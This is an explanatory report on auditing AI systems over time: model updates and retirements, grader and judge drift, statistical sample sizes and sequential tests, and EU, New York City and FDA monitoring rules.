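Providers' documents describe changes both to models and to the systems that run them. OpenAI changes the configuration of its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. Anthropic put its model Fable 5 back into service in July 2026 with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but a new safety filter. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a company could keep requesting the older model and get answers from the newer one.

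Google put this in a changelog on its website, and Facchini reports that the model's responses didn't show it. Providers give dates for model replacements but rarely for changes to how they serve a model. Some offer fixed versions, but even Anthropic, which makes the firmest promise, excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings from it. Facchini read the public terms of five providers and one hosting company and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately.

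*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early measurement of how much an update can change a model's accuracy. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half the numbers were prime, but the June version answered that nearly all of them weren't, so its accuracy was close to chance.

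The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the average answer length fell from 638 characters in the March version to 4 in the June version. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. Most of the drop therefore came from a change in how the model responded to one instruction, and the June version hadn't necessarily become worse at arithmetic. Over the same months, the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

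Customers could choose between these dated versions, so the comparison doesn't show a hidden change. But providers also offer general names that they redirect to newer versions, and a company using such a name could have found that its model had suddenly stopped working for this task.

### The same audit a year later

Facchini examined how such changes affect an audit's result. The prompt told a model to act as an experienced venture capitalist and decide whether to fund a start-up and how much to invest. The pitch, for an AI language-learning tool, stayed the same, while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Each name suggested a gender and one of six origins. Half the founders had studied at Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and half at the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. There were 216 founder profiles, and each model assessed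 every profile 25 times.

Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls to the models over 13 months. The last round added five pitches from other industries. By then, most of the models from the first round were gone:

| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened to it | Notice in the company's policy | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Still available, but OpenAI plans to shut it down in January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
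| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down in June 2026 | None stated | 3.5 months |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it in May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The hosting company Together AI withdrew the type of access that the audit had used in May 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Not known |

OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice stated in their own policies, although OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. All the stated notice periods are shorter than the year for which New York City accepts an audit of a hiring tool.

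With the original pitch, every model favoured founders from the elite universities in every round. The table shows how much more money these founders got on average, counting a refusal as zero. It also gives Cohen's d, which is this gap divided by the standard deviation of the amounts (a measure of how widely they vary).

| September 2025 | September 2026 | Gap in 2025 | Gap in 2026 | d in 2025 | d in 2026 |
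|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | €16,950 | €12,966 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | €16,950 | €24,987 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral Large 2512 | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Whether the preference grew or shrank can depend on the measure. Mistral's gap fell by more than €4,000, but d more than doubled because the new model's amounts varied much less. When OpenAI's customers moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap grew and d fell. An auditor who reported only one of these measures could mislead readers about the update.

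GPT-4.1 was the only model that Facchini could test again under the same name after a year. Together, the audit's nine effects had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). None of the nine changes was significant on its own under the strictest test, which allows for there being only 36 founder names. Nearly all of the fall in the university gap came from the American pair, where Harvard's advantage over Utah shrank from €29,269 to €17,629. The gaps in the British and Chinese pairs hardly changed, so the results don't show that GPT-4.1 favoured elite universities less in general.

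GPT-4.1's d rose only from 0.37 to 0.38 in the five weeks from September to October 2026, which suggests that the change over the year was more than random variation. But in the same five weeks, d rose from 0.71 to 0.88 for Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini repeated each test only once, which isn't enough to establish how much a model normally varies between runs. The 2025 responses also lack a record of which model produced them. The study therefore shows that the answers under one model name changed, but it doesn't establish the cause.

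### A shared bias and evidence about one model

Facchini argues that a whole class of models can share a bias, although the evidence for it comes from one model on one date. Language models learn from similar text, which reflects past investors' preference for graduates of famous universities, so a replacement model is likely to share that preference. When Google withdrew Gemini 2.0 Flash, the audit of it no longer described a model in use, but the model's successor favoured the same founders.

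The preference appeared in all 16 runs with the original pitch, across models from five providers. It was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations of six pitches and six models, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

This supports the general argument less than it seems to. Facchini chose to study this preference partly because the test required an effect present in all models, and developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. All the models did one task, and the pitches differed only in the product and the plans for expanding it. Any capable model has also learned about universities' reputations and might treat them as relevant to an investment. Facchini doesn't claim that the preference is unfair.

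Other effects in the same data were less stable. In 2025, GPT-4.1 favoured founders with French names over those with White American names (d = 0.30), but a year later this effect had fallen to zero. A preference for female founders, however, appeared in all 16 runs. The data therefore suggest that models can share a bias, but an auditor who finds a bias in one model can't assume that others share it.

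Even a shared bias can take a different form in a new model. DeepSeek's old model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than other founders and gave those it funded €30,435 more than other funded founders. Its successor funded elite graduates 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would report that the bias had fallen by two thirds. Tests of several models can suggest which biases to look for in a replacement, but someone still has to measure them in the model an organisation uses.

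### Comparing both models on the same people

Suppose a 2025 audit finds that a model detects a disease in 90% of ill men and 87% of ill women, a gap of 3 percentage points. The developer updates the model, and a 2026 audit finds a gap of 5 points. The update may have made the model less fair, but the patients may also have changed. If the old model would have had a gap of 8 points on the 2026 patients, the update helped. If the standard allowed a gap of 6 points, the model would pass both audits, and reporting only the verdicts would hide the change in the gap.

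A paired comparison avoids this problem by running the old and new models on the same 2026 patients. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, studied how reliable such comparisons are. They compared a regularly updated model with a frozen copy of the original over ten periods, using labelled cases that had played no part in training or in decisions about updates. They measured the effect of updating as

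*D* = average over the periods of (|gap of the updated model| − |gap of the frozen model|).

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a gap counts, not which group it favours. A negative *D* means that updating reduced the average gap.

Using the same people for both models can also make the comparison more precise. If a sample includes, by chance, many women whose illness is hard to detect, both models will do worse on women, and much of this error cancels out when the models are compared. In one of Ceross and Zhu's simulations, this roughly halved the variance of the estimate. But if the old model does worse on women and the new one does worse on men, the same sample widens the old model's gap between the sexes and narrows the new one's. In a simulation of this kind, using the same people raised the variance by about half. The stronger reason for a paired comparison is therefore that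 it keeps a change in the patients from being mistaken for an effect of the update.

Because Ceross and Zhu simulated the data, they knew the true value of *D* and could count wrong verdicts. An audit reached a verdict if its 95% interval, the range of plausible values for *D*, was clear enough to show whether *D* was below −0.5 points, above 0.5 points or in between. In one setting, they ran 2,000 audits with 1,250 cases per period and compared two standard ways of calculating the interval:

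| | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals that contained the true *D* | 92.2% | 84.6% |
| Correct verdicts | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong verdicts | 3 | 43 |
| No verdict | 1,919 | 1,581 |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 3.7% | 10.3% |

Both methods used the same data and gave intervals of the same width, but the basic method flips the interval around the estimate. An auditor who preferred the basic method for its clearer answers would get nearly five times as many correct verdicts but 14 times as many wrong ones. Of the 43 wrong verdicts, 13 were that updating had reduced the gap, when it hadn't done so by the required margin. Most audits reached no verdict by either method, even with 12,500 labelled cases per audit.

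Ignoring the direction of a gap also introduces an error. Even if a model treats two groups equally, chance will make their measured rates differ slightly, and any difference counts as a gap. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, with 500 relevant cases in one group and 2,000 in the other, a frozen model with no real gap had an average measured gap of 2 points. An updated model with a real gap of 5 points was measured almost correctly, so the estimated increase was about 3 points instead of 5. Adding more cases to each period reduces the error, but adding more periods doesn't, because the same error recurs in each one.

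A smaller gap between groups can also hide a higher error rate for one of them. In Ceross and Zhu's comparison based on US census records, updating reduced the average gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people by 0.7 points, but the rate among Black people rose by 0.6 points. When they weighted the records to represent the population, updating increased the gap by 0.5 points instead. An auditor therefore needs to report each group's error rates as well as the gap, and to state which population these figures describe.

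A paired comparison on new cases also requires access to the old model. Only one of Facchini's four pairs of original and successor models, OpenAI's, could be given the same test on the same day. In the other three, the effect of replacing the model is mixed with the effects of anything else that changed over the year.

### When the scoring tool changes

A score can also change when the system's answers stay the same, if the grader changes. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Researchers have often used it to measure how much offensive text a language model produces. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models.

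*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) used the Perspective API to rescore about 100,000 text openings that the dataset's creators had scored with it by 2020. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Many of the changes look like improvements. An opening about arthropods being invertebrate animals went from 0.84, which counts as toxic, to 0.11, and several obscene openings previously rated harmless were now rated toxic. But because of these changes, the tool's old scores can't be compared with its new ones.

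This affected HELM, a public benchmark that had added models at different times and kept their original scores. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of its 37 models. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place.

Old scores can also make a new method look better than it is. A paper on a technique for reducing toxicity compared recent scores for that technique with scores for rival methods taken from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs together, the technique did worse relative to its rivals than the paper had reported.

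Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Researchers who want to link old results to those from another tool have until then to score the same texts with both.

The same problem arises when an evaluator upgrades an AI judge to a newer version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a process that used Mistral-Small 3.1 to score proposals and select the best 30%. Switching to version 3.2, with the same prompts and proposals, changed 59% of the selection. Two random selections of 30% would differ by about 70% on average, so the two versions agreed only a little more than they would have by chance. The new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which left almost no basis for choosing among them.

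A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared successive sizes of the Qwen3 model and successive releases of MiniMax. The only reliable improvement was from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. No MiniMax release reliably improved on the one before it. Upgrading a judge can therefore make new scores impossible to compare with old ones without making them more accurate.

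### Graders who revise their standards

People also change how they grade, often because of the outputs they read. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners set up an evaluation of an AI model that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria in order to grade, but they discovered many of them only while grading. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift".

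Two participants first required every item in an answer to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require it only of most items. Others thought of new criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and several went back to change earlier grades. One participant twice failed an answer that seemed acceptable, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

The participants had at most 40 minutes. Shankar and colleagues doubt that their standards would have settled with more time, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. If so, a new model with new kinds of mistakes would change the criteria again. This makes models harder to compare, because graders who relax a rule partway through will give higher scores to the models whose answers they read afterwards.

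### Keeping part of the evaluation fixed

An evaluator can limit these problems by using fixed versions of the model and the grader and keeping the exact prompts and settings. Facchini could rule out the prompt as the cause of GPT-4.1's changed answers only because the files from both years were identical. But a provider can still change how it serves a fixed version, or retire it. An organisation can avoid this by running a model with publicly available weights on its own computers, but it must then pay for the hardware and can't use models that only their providers can run. A fixed grader also keeps its faults, and may become too weak to grade newer systems.

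Another control is to store the system's outputs and have both the old and the new grader score them. Suppose an AI judge passed 80% of a system's answers in 2025, and a new judge passes 77% of the system's 2026 answers. If the new judge passes only 74% of the stored 2025 answers, it is 6 points stricter, and the system has improved by 3 points by the new judge's standard even though its score fell. Grading the 2026 answers with the old judge would show whether the system also improved by the old judge's standard.

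Regrading shows how two graders differ but not which of them is right, so the evaluator still needs some trusted grades. The evaluator also has to regrade while the old grader is still available. Regrading with an AI judge costs little more than the extra calls, though some answers may get no new score. In *Who Drifted* (2026), which tests ways to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the system, a content filter blocked 3 of 1,498 responses from regrading. Human graders cost much more, and the experts in OpenAI's study of professional work needed over an hour for each comparison. Storing outputs for regrading can also mean keeping patients' or customers' private information for years.

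The third control is a fixed set of test cases. The set for checking the grader should consist of finished texts, so that any change in their scores must come from the grader. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers rescore such a set whenever they add a model, and rescore every older model if the results have changed. The set for checking the system should consist of questions that the system answers again each time, with the same grader scoring the old and new answers.

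Small question sets can detect only large changes in accuracy. Suppose a system answers the same 200 questions before and after an update, and 14 right answers become wrong while 4 wrong ones become right. Accuracy has fallen by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. If answers flipped at the same rate but accuracy fell by only 1 point, the evaluator would need about 3,500 questions to detect the drop. Some answers also flip without any update, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Running the set twice on the same day shows how often this happens, but doubles the cost.

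A fixed set of questions becomes less representative as real cases change, and some of its reference answers may go out of date. If the model runs on its provider's servers, every test also sends the questions to the provider. If the questions end up in the training data of a later version, that version may do better on the test without doing better on anything else.

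## Designing audits that are repeated over time

Fixed test questions and stored outputs help show whether the system or the grader has changed. To measure how well the system handles this month's cases, an auditor also has to draw new cases for each audit and pay someone to work out the right answers.

### One round, from the claim to the expiry date

Suppose a city office uses an AI tool to decide whether applicants qualify for a housing grant. An experienced caseworker can usually work out the answer from the file and the written rules, so the office doesn't have to wait years for an outcome.

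The auditor first writes down the claim to test, in enough detail for someone else to test it again. For example, the claim might be that, for applications received in March 2026, version 4 of the tool made the decision required by the January rules at least 90% of the time, as judged by experienced caseworkers. "The tool is 90% accurate" would be too vague. The detailed claim covers only March, and the same accuracy may not hold in October. The auditor also decides how large a fall in accuracy would matter before seeing the result, so that the result doesn't influence the choice.

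Next, the auditor draws a random sample from the full list of March applications, including those where the tool crashed or staff overrode it. Complaints and feedback forms can't replace this sample. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who warned that people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback unless they are unhappy. If the auditor also wants a result for a small group of applicants, the sample needs extra cases from that group, which are then given less weight in the overall figure.

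Caseworkers then decide the sampled applications again without seeing the tool's answers. Two of them decide some of the same files, and how often they disagree gives a rough estimate of their error rate. If they make mistakes independently and equally often, disagreement on 18% of files means each is wrong about 10% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18).

The auditor can now compare the result with that of the last audit. Suppose the tool was right on 612 of 680 applications in the first audit (90%) and on 585 of 680 in the second (86%). The fall is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from half a point to 7 points. If the grant rules changed between the audits, the caseworkers also need to label one sample under both sets of rules.

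Comparing each audit only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If accuracy drops by 2 points a year, samples of this size will rarely show a clear fall from one year to the next, but after five years a tool that started at 90% will be at 80%. The auditor should therefore also compare each result with the first audit.

Finally, the auditor's report gives the date on which the result expires and lists the events that would end it sooner.

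### How many cases each round needs

To compare two random samples, the number of cases needed in each is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new accuracy. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, which statisticians call 80% power. For a fall from 90% to 85%,

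*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680.

This assumes that the reference answers are correct. If yes-or-no reference answers are wrong 10% of the time, independently of the tool's errors, a tool that is right 90% of the time will score 82%, and one that is right 85% of the time will score 78%. The audit must then detect a fall of 4 points instead of 5, and the scores vary more by chance, so each sample needs about 1,560 cases.

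| True accuracy falls from 90% to | Cases per audit, correct reference answers | Cases per audit, 10% of reference answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3,830 | 9,350 |
| 85% | 680 | 1,560 |
| 80% | 200 | 420 |

The right-hand column also assumes that the caseworkers are equally reliable in both audits. If their error rate rose from 10% to 13% while the tool's accuracy stayed at 90%, the tool's score would fall from 82% to about 80%. A larger sample would only make this false decline look more certain.

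### A tolerated fall or a minimum standard

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals check their AI tools too irregularly and should use formal tests with known error rates instead. It proposes one test for whether accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerated amount since before deployment, and another for whether accuracy is below a fixed minimum.

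The two tests need very different numbers of cases. Suppose accuracy has fallen from 90% to 85% and the auditor tests only for falls. If the standard tolerates a 2-point fall, showing that the fall was larger takes about 1,500 cases in each period. If the standard is a minimum of 90%, about 250 recent cases are enough, because the auditor doesn't need an earlier sample.

Under both tests, a tool passes unless the data show that it is unacceptable. This favours organisations that label few cases. With 50 cases, a tool that is 85% accurate would fail the 90% minimum only about one time in five. Dolin and colleagues say that the first test is useful for demonstrating that performance has held up, but as they write it, it can only demonstrate a decline. A regulator could reverse the burden of proof by requiring evidence that accuracy is above the minimum, so that an organisation that labelled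 too few cases would fail. If the minimum were 85%, a tool that is right 90% of the time would need about 280 cases to have an 80% chance of passing.

Dolin and colleagues suggest checking for a change in the data first, and testing accuracy only after finding one. This saves labels if the first check uses only inputs. However, a check that uses only inputs can miss a change in which answers are correct, and their own test for concept drift needs labels.

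Another proposal is to test whether the tool's errors have moved from one kind of case to another. If accuracy rose from 90% to 95% for applicants under 40 and fell from 90% to 85% for an equal number of older ones, overall accuracy would stay at 90%. But testing many groups makes a false alarm more likely. An auditor who tests 20 groups separately at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one if the results are independent.

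### False alarms from repeated looks

Testing repeatedly over time has the same effect. If the grant office tests a new sample against the 90% minimum every month, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the tool's accuracy is exactly 90% throughout.

With a fixed number of tests, the auditor can divide the 5% significance level among them. Four tests a year would each use a level of 1.25%. Detecting the fall from 90% to 85% by comparing two samples would then take about 970 cases per sample instead of 680.

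A sequential test lets the auditor check the results after every case. In one version, the auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each time the tool is wrong, the auditor multiplies the score by 1.5, which is the error rate the auditor fears divided by the one the standard allows (0.15 / 0.10). Each time the tool is right, the auditor multiplies it by 0.85 / 0.90, or about 0.94. The auditor raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

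If the tool's accuracy is exactly 90%, the score stays the same on average, because 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944 = 1. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the auditor continues. If accuracy is 85% from the start, the alarm goes off after about 260 cases on average.

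This test takes longer to detect a drop in accuracy if the tool does well first. After 500 cases at 90% accuracy, the score will typically have shrunk to about 0.004. If accuracy then falls to 85%, the alarm comes about 700 cases later on average, because the score first has to climb back to 1.

An alternative called CUSUM avoids this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1. It detects the fall in about 180 cases on average, however long the tool has been doing well. But it has no lifetime limit on false alarms, and the auditor can expect one roughly every 1,800 cases. That seems a good tradeoff for the grant office, as long as an alarm leads to a closer look and not to immediate withdrawal of the tool.

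Neither version helps much if answers arrive years late, as they do in breast screening.

### Treating an audit as a watch on constraints

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, propose that auditing should be continuous. They define it as monitoring, under uncertainty, whether a system violates set constraints, such as a limit on unfairness or unsafe behaviour. The auditor estimates the risk of a violation and steps in when that risk is too high.

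Suppose the grant tool must be right at least 85% of the time, and it gets 585 of 680 sampled cases right, or 86%. An ordinary audit might pass it. An auditor following the proposal could report a roughly one in four chance that the tool's true accuracy is below 85%, assuming all levels of accuracy were equally plausible beforehand. The city could then decide whether to accept that risk or pay for more labels.

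The method depends on first agreeing what the constraint is. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it was biased because its false-positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, because its scores were equally well calibrated for each group. Invented numbers show how both sides can be right about the same data:

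| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffended | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged as high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and reoffended | 40 | 16 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of people who didn't reoffend but were flagged | 20% | 5% |

More data wouldn't settle this disagreement. When audits are repeated, someone has to choose the measure before the first audit. Otherwise, the organisation could later switch to whichever measure its tool passes.

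The position paper by Vadlamani and colleagues doesn't test whether continuous auditing works better than periodic auditing. It defines an audit as successful if developers use the findings to change the model and the new model passes. But developers may just tune the model to the sampled cases, so the next audit needs cases they haven't seen.

### Yearly, after an event, or all the time

Auditing at a fixed interval is simple to enforce, because anyone can see whether an audit is overdue. It also catches changes that nobody noticed. However, a yearly audit will detect a sudden fall six months late on average, plus the time needed for labelling. More frequent audits reduce this delay but cost more. If the grant office can afford only 680 labels a year and splits them among four audits, each audit can reliably detect only a fall from 90% to about 79%.

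Some events justify an audit before the next scheduled one. A model update can immediately make the last result irrelevant. A change in the grant rules can too, but it has a published date, so the office can prepare for it. An alarm based on inputs is a weaker trigger, because it may go off when accuracy hasn't changed and fail to go off when it has. Audits triggered only by events also miss changes that nobody notices, such as a provider's unannounced changes to its model. An organisation that decides for itself which updates are big enough to require an audit also has an incentive to classify them as minor.

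Continuous monitoring makes most sense when errors are dangerous and correct answers arrive quickly. It can use a random sample rather than every case. The grant office could have caseworkers label 15 random applications a week, or 780 a year, compared with 680 for a single yearly sample. With the CUSUM test, the office would detect a fall to 85% after about 12 weeks on average. But if its own staff run the checks, nobody outside the office has confirmed the result.

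This office would probably do best to combine the three. It could label a few cases every week, have an outsider audit the tool once a year, and bring the audit forward after an update, a rule change or an alarm. The auditor could reuse the weekly labels after checking some of them, if the office drew the cases at random and kept the original files.

### What institutions ask for

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues surveys problems and sets no rules. It draws on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers. It lists missing reference answers, drift and the burden of long-term tracking as barriers to checking whether a system still works as intended, and the lack of agreed baselines and thresholds as a gap. Workshop participants asked how often to monitor, what should trigger a new evaluation and how monitoring differs from an audit, and the report leaves all three questions open. It quotes Dolin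 and colleagues alongside participants on both missing answers and drift, so the two publications are not fully independent evidence.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on their systems' performance "throughout their lifetime" to check that the systems still comply with the Act, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*. The data can come from deployers (the organisations that use the systems) or from other sources. The article doesn't specify who should supply reference answers, how many a provider needs, how often to check or how long results remain valid. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which could fill some of these gaps.

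European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, and lawmakers did not postpone the article on monitoring. But the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as biometric identification and the administration of justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

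If a high-risk system is already in use when the EU AI Act's requirements start to apply, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore keep using an unchanged system indefinitely without having to monitor it under the Act, even though the system can become less accurate as its cases or the right answers change.

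New York City has a much clearer rule about when an audit expires. The Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes Local Law 144 of 2021 as the first US law of its kind on automated hiring tools. An employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The audit remains valid for a year even if the vendor replaces the model a week later.

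The law's audits compare how often a tool selects or favourably scores people of different sexes and of different races or ethnicities, so they don't need reference answers about who would have done the job well. This makes the yearly rule practical, but the audits don't measure whether a tool picks good employees, and a tool that chose applicants at random would do well.

The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), tells its clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the city's consumer and worker protection department, which has gained money and staff. That makes it riskier to ignore the department's rules in general, but it doesn't show how many employers have had their hiring tools audited.

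Dolin and colleagues report that US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidelines for medical AI emphasise statistically valid monitoring of how devices perform in real use. They also cite a 2024 review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review was about gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may have plans they haven't disclosed, but the figure still suggests a wide gap between the guidelines and what manufacturers report doing. Dolin and colleagues describe no FDA rule on where reference answers should come from or when a result expires.

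### Who pays for the answers

Whoever pays for the labels has a reason to buy few of them. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants saw cost as a barrier, and one said monitoring features need customers' support because customers otherwise have no incentive to pay extra for them. The EU's rules make the provider responsible for monitoring, but the deployer often has the files and the staff who can judge them. If a software company sells the grant tool to 50 cities, each city may expect the company to pay for labels, while the company may expect the cities to provide them free. To settle this, the contract can state how many cases the city will label each year and who pays.

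Regulators can recover some of their costs. For certain high-risk systems, the EU's AI Office will arrange tests before the systems go on the market and charge the provider. That fee pays for an assessment before release, so it doesn't fund fresh labels five years later.

The auditor also has to decide whether to use caseworkers' time on more cases or on more accurate reference answers. Suppose each caseworker is wrong 10% of the time. If three of them judge each case independently and the majority decides, the reference answer is wrong only about 3% of the time. Each audit then needs about 870 cases instead of 1,560 to detect the fall from 90% to 85%. But judging 870 cases three times each takes about 2,600 judgments, so it takes less work to have one caseworker judge each of 1,560 cases. At half an hour per case, that still takes 780 hours.

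This calculation applies only to detecting a change. If the city wants to know the tool's actual accuracy, or whether it decided a particular application correctly, better answers may be worth the extra money. The calculation also assumes that the caseworkers don't make the same mistakes as each other.

### Reading real people's files

Live cases contain private information. A housing application may include a person's income, health and family circumstances, and the applicant probably didn't expect an outside auditor to read it. According to work cited by Rao and colleagues, companies can't legally share some activity logs without users' consent, and their promises to business customers may also prevent sharing.

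Asking for consent can bias the random sample. Suppose 60% of applicants agree, and the tool is right for 92% of them but only 82% of the rest, perhaps because people with complicated circumstances are more reluctant to share them. The auditor would measure 92% accuracy, although the accuracy for all applicants is 88%. Removing personal details from the files avoids the need for consent in some cases, but the caseworker may need those details to decide who qualifies.

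Checking for bias can require even more sensitive information, such as ethnic origin. EU law already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The 2026 regulation extended this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. It covers only work on bias, so an auditor who wants sensitive data to measure overall accuracy needs another legal basis.

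As a compromise, the office's own caseworkers can label the cases, while the auditor draws the sample, sees the results without names and rechecks a small random selection of files on the premises. The auditor then depends partly on the office's honesty, but far fewer private files reach an outsider. Privacy can also be a reason to have three caseworkers judge each file. This costs more, but it means opening the files of 870 people instead of 1,560.
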